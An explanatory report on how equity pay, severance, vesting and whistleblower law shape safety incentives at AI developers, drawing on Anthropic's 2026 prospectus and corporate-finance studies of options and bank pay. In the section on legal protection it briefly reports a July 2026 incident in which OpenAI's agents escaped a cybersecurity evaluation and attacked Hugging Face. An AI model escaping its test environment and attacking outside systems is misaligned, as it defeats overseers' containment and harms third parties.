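Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of what he had written. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger presumably holds a good deal of Anthropic equity, so equity doesn't silence everyone. But Hubinger was confirming a belief about AI in general, which Anthropic's leaders have often expressed. An employee who revealed that the company had ignored a failed test would take a much greater risk.

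### What the law protects

Employees who report AI risks in the United States have patchy legal protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while the federal laws that cover private companies mostly deal with specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further by protecting some warnings about safety. But Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, say it covers only warnings about "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A flaw that might cost customers $200 million without injuring anyone would fall below that threshold. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees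 who qualify.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues apply this test to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned the government, but the bill probably would have.

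The bill covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. At an AI developer, that remedy's value would depend heavily on whether a court counted lost equity as pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own managers as people she could warn, but not the general public, whom Coxon and Kokotajlo chose to address.

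Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and an employee in a similar position would have to consider that a court might not be able to either.

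The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse in January if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it. Senators from both parties sponsored it, so they could introduce it again.

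Even if Grassley's bill passed, it would protect employees only from retaliation. If the engineer's warning lowered the share price, her own shares would lose value without the company doing anything to her. The US securities regulator pays rewards to people who report securities fraud, and these rewards can offset such a loss, but the bill offers no reward for reporting a dangerous model.

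## What Anthropic's prospectus shows about pay

A journalist revealed OpenAI's exit terms, but Anthropic had to publish its executives' terms itself because companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose what they pay their leaders. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

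### Executive pay in 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, as Financial Express reported from the filing. This included a salary of $654,167, RSUs valued at $9.26 million and options valued at $4.03 million. Most of the rest was personal security and a share buyback. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had the same salary and equity awards, but her security cost less, so her total was $16.41 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250, nearly all of it salary, because he got no new equity that year.

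These totals are a poor guide to what the executives stand to gain. Companies report equity at its estimated value on the grant date, and Anthropic's share price has risen greatly since then. Amodei's 2025 equity awards, reported at $13.3 million, would be worth about $223 million at the IPO price of $83. Rao had by far the lowest reported pay, but the options he received when he joined in 2024 are worth over $1.1 billion.

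| Award | Recipient | Size | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 options, strike price $1.30 | Rao | 14,000,000 | $1,144m |
| June 2025 options, strike price $2.38 | Each Amodei | 992,500 | $80m |
| June 2025 RSUs | Each Amodei | 1,717,000 | $143m |
| February 2026 options, strike price $17.66 | Each Amodei | 1,431,490 | $94m |
| February 2026 RSUs | Each Amodei | 2,374,010 | $197m |
| February 2026 options, strike price $17.66 | Rao | 1,122,840 | $73m |
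| February 2026 RSUs | Rao | 1,862,140 | $155m |
| July 2026 RSUs | Each Amodei | 537,430 | $45m |

Two other figures from the filing confirm that Rao's 2024 grant was for 14 million options. The grant vests over 48 months, so about 5.83 million options should have vested after 20 months, which matches the number he had exercised or could exercise at the end of 2025. Anthropic also estimated that his unvested equity was worth $134 million at a share price of $17.66. The remaining 8.17 million options, at a gain of $16.36 each, are worth the same amount.

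The share price is now so far above even the $17.66 strike price that holders of these options gain and lose almost as shareholders do. But Anthropic doesn't grant options with a strike price below the current share price, so any new ones would start out convex, meaning that holders would gain more from a rise in the share price than they would lose from an equal fall.

### Vesting, severance and clawback

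The 2025 options vested monthly during that year. A quarter of Rao's hiring grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. The Amodeis' 2025 RSUs were due to vest quarterly, starting with one-twelfth on 20 February 2026, but none could vest until the registration for the listing took effect. The July 2026 RSUs had the same condition. If a twelfth came due each quarter, then by mid-November about 429,000 of each Amodei's 2025 RSUs, worth $36 million at the IPO price, had come due but were unvested pending the listing.

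The reported conditions concern only continued service and the listing, so an executive who stays in her job receives the same number of shares whether or not her models pass their safety tests. Safety affects her pay only through the share price.

New severance terms date from October 2026. A dismissal without cause, or a resignation for "good reason", would bring each of the Amodeis two years' salary and Rao one year's, according to Financial Express. All three would also get another 12 months of vesting on awards that depend only on service. For Rao, a year of the 2024 grant is 3.5 million options, which would be worth $286 million at the IPO price. (He has a separate protection if Anthropic is sold. All his unvested equity can vest if he is dismissed around the time of the sale.)

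With severance this large, Rao would lose much less money if he were fired for opposing a launch. But he would also receive it if he were fired for pushing a reckless launch, unless Anthropic could show that this counted as cause. If he resigned in protest, he might get nothing, since "good reason" in such contracts usually means a pay cut or a demotion rather than a disagreement about safety.

Anthropic's clawback policy lets it recover pay after a financial restatement (a correction to published accounts). US rules require listed companies to have such a policy. If an executive hid a failed safety test and the model later caused serious harm, Anthropic couldn't use this policy to recover her pay as long as its published accounts were accurate. Anthropic also bans executives from hedging their shares or using them as collateral, so they can't protect themselves from a fall in the share price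 while still holding the stock.

### Who sets and supervises pay

The board approved the February awards. Since the listing, its compensation committee has been responsible for executive pay. Outside directors are due $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 a year in RSUs, plus fees for sitting on committees. About three-quarters of their pay before committee fees is therefore in equity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on how the company governs itself, says that paying directors in shares "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". It lists this among the ways ordinary companies make directors accountable to stockholders, the arrangement Anthropic wanted to modify.

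The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If a member opposed a release and the share price fell by 10%, they would lose $32,500 on a year's RSUs, which is probably too little to sway a wealthy person. But directors can also buy shares, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. A 10% fall would then cost him another $300,000, three times his annual cash fee.

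### The founders' stakes

Anthropic's seven co-founders each held about 240 million shares before the listing. Each sold 3.4 million in the offering, for about $280 million, and kept 98.6% of their shares. Each remaining stake is worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, according to Forbes' calculations reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

Dario Amodei's 2026 awards are worth $335 million at the same price, or less than 2% of his stake. Even if Anthropic made all of those awards conditional on safety, he would lose less by missing the conditions than from a 2% fall in the share price. Changing the terms of new awards can therefore do little to affect the financial incentives of a founder who already owns this much stock. It could have a much larger effect on the incentives of Rao and of the thousands of employees who joined recently and whose equity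 is mostly unvested.

Anthropic expects to keep paying those employees in stock. From 2027 to 2036, it can add new shares to its equity plan each year, up to 5% of its outstanding stock. Anthropic's outstanding shares are worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5% would be about $55 billion. Anthropic can add fewer shares than this, but the limit is high enough that it could make large future awards with safety conditions attached. Staff will also be able to spend up to 15% of their pay on shares at a 15% discount, which would tie more of their savings to the share price.

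### What a pledge to give shares away changes

Suppose a founder has $20 billion of stock and intends to keep her non-binding pledge to give 80% of it away. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost her $2 billion, of which she would have donated $1.6 billion and kept $400 million. Her own share would fall from $4 billion to $3.6 billion, which would hardly change her life.

The loss to her charities could matter much more to her. If they can prevent a death for every $5,000 they receive, $1.6 billion would prevent 320,000 deaths. So a founder who cares about preventing those deaths could have a stronger reason to protect the share price than one who only wants to be rich.

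The same concern for strangers should make her more careful about releases that could hurt them. In the earlier example, Release B raised a developer's value by $7.8 billion on average but caused $20 billion of expected external harm. A founder with 1.3% of that developer would gain about $101 million on average and would give $81 million of that to charity. The expected harm is almost 250 times the donation, so she should oppose the release unless she thinks a dollar of her donation does about 250 times as much good as preventing a dollar of harm.

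A pledge may also make a founder more willing to release a model for financial reasons, because she can tell herself that the money is for other people. She might underestimate the model's risks if her plans for doing good depend on its success.

Employees can also pledge shares to charity, and a company could encourage this by matching their donations. But matching would give donors more reason to care about the share price. If the company added one share for every share donated, a fall in the price would cost the charity twice as much as it would without matching.

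Founders may already have given some of their shares to charity. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares, worth about $384 million at the IPO price, that belong to donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts whose donors can recommend how to spend the money but can't take it back. His right to vote the shares is irrevocable, so giving shares away doesn't necessarily reduce a founder's control over the company.

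### Votes without a financial stake

Anthropic has created several kinds of shares that carry votes but no right to profit. One kind, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and "financially disinterested". They lose no money if a director they choose blocks a profitable release. The trustees choose directors but don't manage the company. The directors receive much of their pay in stock, and they supervise executives whose wealth is almost entirely in stock.

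The founders together hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. By contrast, SpaceX's June 2026 listing concentrated power in Elon Musk alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

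Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined the filing in his newsletter thezvi, says these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 10,000 shares would have about ten times the votes of one who has pledged 1,000, however many shares either keeps. This gives more influence to people who plan to keep less of the money. It also favours early employees, who have the most shares to pledge. Their charities still benefit when the share price rises.

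According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to make the board take Altman back in 2023, but Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal way to prevail. That could be useful if the trustees made a serious mistake or someone hostile gained control of the trust. But it also means that people with billions of dollars in equity can overrule the trustees, who are the only people in the structure supposed to have none.

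### The delayed training run

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

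On 30 November, five weeks after the filing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to postpone pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects. The delay did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

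The cost to the founders is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have increased that by 20%, selling it six weeks later would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue, roughly 0.1% of the company's value. If the share price fell by the same proportion, each founder would lose about $20 million. But according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a competitor used that time to win customers and Anthropic's value fell by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion. The decision is good evidence that the founders will accept a loss near the lower figure, but weaker evidence that they would accept one near the higher figure.

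Anthropic may also get some of the money back. Its model weights are among its most valuable property, so protecting them from theft benefits shareholders as well as the public. And outsiders can't easily check whether the training run would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

The timing also reduced the immediate financial cost of the delay. Amodei announced it 11 days after trading began, so the news could not lower the price at which Anthropic and its founders had just sold shares. The founders can't sell most of their remaining stock for up to a year after the listing, so they have more reason to care about the share price in late 2027, when a six-week delay may matter little, than about how investors react in the first week. Most other holders can't sell for up to 180 days, although employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

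The founders' votes also protect them from shareholders who dislike the decision to delay. An executive without that protection could lose her job for the same decision, and she would probably lose her unvested shares too unless her severance terms were as generous as Rao's.

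## Stock options, vesting dates and corporate risk-taking

Anthropic's prospectus lists what its executives hold, but investors can't learn from it how those executives would behave if their equity had different terms. Corporate finance researchers have studied that question for decades at large listed American companies. They have mostly looked at chief executives (CEOs), and at how much of their equity pay comes as stock options and when it vests.

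### Why a simple correlation proves little

Companies that pay their CEOs heavily in options tend to have more volatile share prices. Volatility, the usual measure of risk in this research, is the standard deviation of a share's returns over a year. A share with an average return of 10% and a volatility of 30% would end most years between a 20% loss and a 40% gain.

Researchers have reported a correlation between stock options and corporate risk-taking since at least 1987, according to Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*. This doesn't establish that options cause risk-taking. A biotechnology company with one unproven drug might give its CEO options because its shareholders want her to gamble on the drug, while a water utility might pay its CEO mostly in salary because its shareholders want steady dividends. The biotechnology company's shares would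 be more volatile even if pay had no effect on either CEO's decisions.

Boards adjust CEO pay when their company's risk changes. Gormley and colleagues studied companies whose business suddenly became riskier, and found that within three years their boards had made new CEO pay less sensitive to both the share price and its volatility. The CEOs also cashed in over $1 million more of their options than CEOs at similar companies did. Because risk affects pay, researchers testing whether pay affects risk have to find changes in pay that risk didn't cause.

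### Delta and vega

The delta of an executive's equity is the change in its value when the share price rises by 1%. Its vega is the change in its value when the share price's volatility rises by one percentage point, say from 32% to 33%.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, give the example of an executive who receives 28,128 ten-year options with a strike price of $100 when the share price is also $100. With volatility of 32%, an interest rate of 6% and a dividend rate of 3%, the grant is worth $1 million under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options. The table compares the grant with $1 million of ordinary shares.

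| Holding worth $1 million | Delta: share price rises 1% | Vega: volatility rises from 32% to 33% | Volatility rises to 37% and the share price falls 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,128 options struck at $100 | +$16,400 | +$19,000 | +$11,000 |
| 10,000 shares | +$10,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |

The last column shows a gamble that lowers the company's value and makes its future more uncertain. A shareholder loses $50,000, but the option holder gains slightly, because wider swings make a very high share price more likely and her options can't be worth less than zero however far the price falls.

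Options can also discourage risk-taking. The same $1 million has a delta of $16,400 as options and $10,000 as shares, so an option holder's wealth moves more when the share price changes. An executive who dislikes risk may therefore try to keep the price steady. Theory alone can't establish whether this effect of delta outweighs the incentive to take risks that comes from vega.

An option's vega, the sensitivity of its value to share-price volatility, depends on how its strike price compares with the current share price. Options struck far below the current price, like most of Anthropic's, have almost no vega, and restricted stock units (RSUs) have none by the usual definition.

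### Do options make chief executives take more risk?

Ideally, researchers would assign options to CEOs by lottery. Shue and Townsend came fairly close by using the fact that many boards set option grants in cycles, usually of two years. On a "fixed-value" plan, the CEO gets options worth the same amount each year until a new cycle begins, when the amount usually jumps. They predicted when each new cycle would start from the length of the one before, so that boards that moved a raise forward for their own reasons would not distort the result. In the predicted years, grants grew by about 15% more than in other years.

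They also compared these CEOs with others on fixed-number plans, who get the same number of options each year. If the share price rises by 20%, a fixed grant of 28,128 options becomes worth $1.2 million, while a CEO on a fixed-value plan gets fewer options, still worth $1 million. A good year for the whole industry therefore increases the value of only the fixed-number grant, even though neither CEO caused it.

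The data cover CEOs of S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2010, and the test based on new cycles uses 3,692 yearly observations. The two methods gave similar estimates. A 10% larger option grant raised volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%, which would take the median company's volatility from 29% to about 30%. Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing. Debt makes shares more volatile because lenders are owed the same payments whether profits rise or fall, so shareholders absorb the changes. The effect on investment was too small to distinguish from chance.

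Shue and Townsend also checked whether something else about the start of a cycle, such as a product launch timed to match it, might explain the result. Companies didn't announce more new products in those years, and volatility rose only when the CEO's options increased.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. In the $1 million example, a 10% larger grant would increase what the executive gains from an extra point of volatility by only about $1,900, which seems too little to persuade her to change how much the company borrows. The margin of error is also wide, with the increase in volatility ranging from roughly 1% to 6%. Because typical raises were 10% to 15%, we can infer little from the estimate about huge awards. Shue and Townsend warn that very large grants could make a CEO more cautious, since so much of her wealth would depend on the company.

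Gormley and colleagues doubted an earlier version of this method because it assumes that boards choose the type and length of their plans without considering the effect on risk. Shue and Townsend replied that their method requires only that the timing of raises be unrelated to other causes of risk.

Gormley and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a sudden change in risk to test whether CEOs with different pay reacted differently. The change came from a US government report that lists chemicals known to cause cancer. When the government adds a chemical, companies whose workers have already handled it face lawsuits and new rules that they could not have planned for. A typical liability was around 5% of a company's assets. The sample contained 143 exposed companies, affected between 1985 and 2004, and 341 unexposed companies in similar industries.

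After a listing, the variance of exposed companies' share returns rose by about 60% on average, which means that volatility, its square root, rose by about a quarter. A CEO who dislikes risk would then try to make the company safer. CEOs with high vega, measured a year before the listing, did less of this. They cut research spending by less, built up less cash and were less likely to buy unrelated businesses to spread the risk. When a CEO's vega was one standard deviation higher, or about $121,000 per point of volatility, the increase in variance was roughly 50% larger. Delta had the opposite effect, as CEOs with more wealth tied to the share price reduced borrowing more and saved more cash.

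The results for cash, research and acquisitions held up in every check, but the result for borrowing disappeared in one. The exposure data came from an industry-level survey completed in 1983, so some companies in the exposed group may have stopped using the chemical. Bold people may also seek out jobs that pay in options, and the researchers could not fully rule out that the CEOs' personalities explained the difference.

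*Swinging for the fences* links CEOs' stock options to both big losses and big gains, with big losses more common. This fits the gamble in the table, but boards may have given more options to CEOs at companies that were already prone to extreme results.

### The accounting reform that seemed to change little

Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, reached a different conclusion. Until 2005, American companies could grant options at the current share price without recording any expense, which made options look free. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, ended this. Companies then reduced options' share of CEO pay by about 17 percentage points on average and replaced them with bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards.

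The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options the most, whether or not they stood to benefit from a CEO who takes risks. The accounting treatment of options therefore seems to have been a major reason for granting them. More importantly, vega fell considerably while delta changed only modestly. If vega drives risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign that they did.

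Delta barely moved, so it can't account for this. One possible explanation is that vega fell less than it seemed to. Shue and Townsend point out that many companies replaced options with performance shares, which pay nothing unless the company reaches a target and progressively more above it. These also have a convex payoff, but nobody can calculate their vega from the available data.

The rule also applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and nobody can tell how volatility would have changed without it. Companies had known about the rule for years, and over a hundred had voluntarily started recording the expense as early as 2002, as Gormley and colleagues note. Changes to new grants also take time to matter. In their own study, options and shares from before the shock still made up almost half of a CEO's vega three years later.

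*The causal effect of option pay on corporate risk management* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2016) includes the missing comparison. It studies the same reform, but only in oil and gas companies, which can hedge against a fall in energy prices by agreeing on a selling price in advance. Companies that had paid their CEOs in options hedged much more after the reform than similar companies that had never paid in options or had already been recording them as an expense.

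Together, the studies make it likely that options increase risk-taking, and that the effect is easiest to see in decisions a CEO can make quickly and alone. She can order more hedging or borrowing within weeks, and the change shows up clearly in the accounts. A company's overall volatility also depends on competitors, customers and the economy, so the effect of a change in one person's pay could easily be hard to detect. Releasing an AI model is also a quick decision, but more people take part in it, and none of these studies covered anything similar.

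### Pay that disappears if the company fails

Options make executives less worried about losses. Inside debt, which is the pensions and deferred pay that a company owes its managers and that they may lose if it goes bankrupt, is supposed to make them more worried. Much like a lender, a manager who holds inside debt gets the same fixed sum however well the company does, and risks losing it only if the company collapses.

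Release B in the earlier example has a 2% chance of destroying the developer, but an executive with $2 million in shares would still gain $156,000 from it on average. Suppose the company also owes her a pension, and she would get none of it in a bankruptcy. Each $1 million of pension gives the release an expected cost of $20,000, so the pension would have to reach $7.8 million, almost four times the value of her shares, before she lost money on average. (If she dislikes risk, a smaller one might be enough.)

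Inside debt would give her no reason to avoid Release A, which loses shareholders money on average but can't bankrupt the developer, because the company would still owe her the full pension. The same is true of a release that does $1 billion of harm to outsiders, if the company can comfortably pay the damages or never has to pay them.

If the company puts deferred pay in a fund that its creditors can't touch, the executive will get paid even after a bankruptcy, and the incentive for caution disappears. Inside debt is as hard to study as options are, because executives can often choose how much of their pay to defer. A cautious person who expects the company to last has more reason to leave money in it, and would probably run the company cautiously anyway.

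### Vesting dates and long-term investment

Options affect how an executive feels about uncertainty, and vesting dates affect which share price she cares about. An executive who plans to sell next month wants a high price then, and an easy way to get one is to cut spending that investors won't miss until later.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* by adding up the stock and options that each CEO had due to vest in each quarter. They used vesting equity instead of actual sales because a CEO who knows that the company's prospects are poor may both sell shares and cut investment. Boards set most vesting dates years in advance, when nobody could know the company's opportunities in a particular quarter.

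CEOs sold more equity when more of it vested. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity came with an extra $140,000 of equity sales in the same quarter, 16% above the average. It also came with slower growth in research and capital spending. On an annual basis, the reduction was 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $20 million for a company with $10 billion of assets. This equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets in the sample.

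The CEOs seem to have made sure that investors noticed the higher profits. Their companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and the CEOs' share sales clustered just after the good news.

Edmans and colleagues tested two other explanations for this pattern. CEOs may normally overspend on projects that make their companies bigger without making them more valuable, and a coming share sale may prompt them to cut the waste. The researchers looked for signs of a wider efficiency drive, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. Boards might also have arranged for equity to vest when they expected fewer good projects. The result did not change when the researchers left out all grants less than two years old, which are the most likely to reflect current plans.

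But neither test shows that the lost projects were good. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is hard to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value. Researchers can see how much a company spends, but not what the cancelled projects would have earned.

Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found a similar effect using the same accounting reform that Hayes and colleagues studied. The new rule would have required companies to record an expense for old options that had not yet vested. To avoid this, 723 companies let their CEOs' options vest early, which reduced the long-term incentives from these CEOs' unvested equity by 78%.

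The timing depended on when a company's financial year happened to end. Companies had to comply from their first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so those whose years ended between June and December tended to speed up vesting in 2005, and the rest in 2006. Ladika and Sautner could therefore compare companies that had already sped up vesting with similar ones that had not yet needed to, a comparison group that Hayes and colleagues lacked.

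Investment fell by $14 million at the median company that let options vest early, and the CEOs whose incentives had shortened the most made the biggest cuts. Profits and share prices rose temporarily. Over the following year, the CEOs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received. Since they gained from the temporary rise, short-term incentives seem a more plausible explanation for the cuts than an effort to improve efficiency.

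If shorter horizons reduce investment, longer ones might improve results. Edmans and colleagues report that Flammer and Bansal tested this with shareholder votes on proposals to increase long-term pay. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed performed better in the long run than those where one narrowly failed. A company where a proposal wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49%, so the difference in performance likely came from the proposal.

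*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) uses a theoretical model to show that longer vesting can also encourage short-term thinking in a CEO who might be replaced. With four years of unvested equity, she may choose projects that produce quick results so that the board keeps her until the equity vests. At an AI developer, she might refuse to delay a model for the same reason. Severance terms that let some equity vest after a dismissal, as Anthropic's now do, would reduce her fear of losing her equity.

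Safety work resembles the investment examined in these studies. It costs money now and may prevent losses years later, and investors can't easily tell when a company does less of it. A developer that cut its testing budget by $20 million would report higher profits at once, while a missed flaw might not be discovered until after the executives had sold their shares.

At Anthropic, the temptation should be greatest when the restrictions on selling shares end in 2027. Monthly or quarterly vesting avoids a single large vesting date, but an executive who sells a little every quarter still has a short-term interest in the share price. A company could also stop executives from selling for a year or two after their equity vests, or avoid scheduling major releases just before a tender offer.

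### Staff below the top

Unlike a CEO, the hypothetical engineer with 20,000 of a developer's one billion shares can't decide how much her company borrows or invests. Nothing she does in an ordinary week moves the share price much, so high vega would give her a reason to want more risk, but she would have little power to create it.

She has more influence in a few situations, such as when she finds a flaw just before a launch or signs off on a safety test she doubts. The study of accounting fraud described earlier, which found larger option grants at companies where nobody spoke up, is closer to these situations than any study of CEOs' borrowing.

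Options may also affect what staff choose to work on. A researcher who holds options loses little if an ambitious project fails and could gain a lot if it succeeds. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* lists research that links managers' option pay to more research spending and innovation. If the same is true of staff, a developer that replaced options with cash would discourage some reckless projects and some valuable ones. Safety research could suffer too, because many of its projects are unlikely to succeed. But an individual researcher gets only a tiny part of any increase in the share price from her project, and she may care far more about the work itself.

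### Volatility is a poor measure of harm

The studies of options measure risk to a company's owners, which can be very different from risk to everyone else. Only Release B could harm anyone outside the company, but the standard deviation of the developer's value is $14.7 billion under Release A and $15.4 billion under Release B, so by this measure the two are almost equally risky.

The companies in the carcinogen study are the closest parallel to an AI developer that discovers its product is more dangerous than it thought. The cautious CEOs in that study borrowed less, saved cash and bought unrelated businesses. These steps helped their companies survive the lawsuits but did not improve the health of the workers who had handled the chemicals. Gormley and colleagues did not measure whether cautious CEOs also did more to protect workers, so the results can't show whether lower vega would have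 helped those workers.

Some of the evidence applies to catastrophes that would destroy the developer along with much else. Most equity at AI developers is now RSUs or options with strike prices far below the share price. The value of both depends heavily on the share price (high delta) and little on its volatility (low vega), so holders should want to avoid losing everything, though how strongly depends on what else they own.

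Suppose an executive has $2.5 million, of which $2 million is in the developer's shares. Release B would make her $156,000 richer on average, but it carries a 2% chance of leaving her with only $500,000. Economists often model dislike of risk with a formula in which each extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Under the version Gormley and colleagues use in their theoretical example (power utility with a relative risk aversion of two), that 2% chance is enough to make her narrowly reject Release B.

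If she then sells half her shares at a tender offer, she has $1 million in the company and $1.5 million elsewhere. She would now accept Release B, because she could live comfortably on her savings if the company failed. Selling shares reduces what she can gain from a reckless release, but it also reduces her fear of ruin, which affects her decision more. Frequent tender offers could therefore make staff more willing to approve a release that might destroy the company.

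## Bankers' pay after 2008: deferral and clawback

Bankers who sell their shares early keep the money even if the bank later fails. After the 2008 financial crisis, many regulators decided that banks had paid staff too soon for profits that later turned into losses. They made banks hold back part of each bonus so the bank could cancel it if something went wrong. Banks therefore have more than a decade of experience with deferral, malus (cancelling pay before it vests) and clawback (recovering it afterwards).

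### Did pay cause the crisis?

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) noted that an important assumption behind the reforms was that executives' pay had encouraged them to take excessive risks. Sceptics replied that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had held large amounts of their own banks' stock. If the collapses had ruined these executives too, their pay could hardly explain the risks they took.

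In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) examined whether the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had financially ruined the banks' top executives. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each bank took out a combined total of about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman in cash bonuses and share sales. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares the executives had owned in 2000, so they made a large net gain despite losing most of the value of the shares they still held at the end. In a newspaper article, *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, the three authors wrote that the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership.

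*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared CEO incentives and performance in the crisis across many banks. Banks whose CEOs had incentives better aligned with shareholders' interests did no better, and some evidence suggests they did worse. Banks that paid their CEOs more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse. The CEOs did not sell down their shares before or during the crisis, and they lost enormous sums.

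The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a CEO owns $50 million of her bank's shares in 2000. Over the next eight years she takes out $150 million in bonuses and share sales, and she still has $200 million of stock when the crisis wipes it out. She has lost $200 million since the eve of the crisis but gained $100 million since 2000.

CEOs held on to their shares, which suggests that most of them did not see the crisis coming and counts against the idea that they knowingly led their banks towards collapse. But a CEO who doesn't expect a disaster may still worry less about the remote chance of one if she has already put $150 million aside. Bebchuk and colleagues can't show that this happened, because they had no comparison group of banks whose executives had cashed out less. Their evidence mainly removes one reason for thinking it couldn't have happened.

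Shareholders of a bank with a lot of debt can gain from gambles that lose money on average, which helps explain why alignment with shareholders did not help. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and owes $97 billion, which leaves $3 billion for shareholders. It can make a bet that is equally likely to raise its assets to $104 billion or reduce them to $92 billion. If the bet succeeds, the shareholders have $7 billion. If it fails, they have nothing, and the lenders are $5 billion short. On average, the bet loses $2 billion, but the shareholders gain $0.5 billion while the lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, lose $2.5 billion.

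A CEO who cared only about her shareholders would take this bet, just as she would approve Release B in the earlier example. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because banks did not assign incentives to CEOs at random.

Paying the CEO's bonus in shares four years later wouldn't necessarily change her mind, because the bet raises the average value of those shares too. A deferred bonus of a fixed sum, which she would lose if the bank failed, would discourage her more, as other forms of inside debt do. A rule that lets the bank cancel her bonus for taking the bet would also discourage her more.

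### The UK rules

The UK has some of the most detailed rules on deferring and clawing back bankers' pay. Its first pay code for banks, in 2010, required them to defer a large part of bonuses for at least three years, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?*. In 2014 the European Union capped bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. The UK tightened its own rules the next year, with deferral periods of three, five or seven years, depending on seniority, and clawback periods of seven to ten years, according to CMS Law-Now (2015). It dropped the bonus cap in 2023 and shortened deferral in October 2025.

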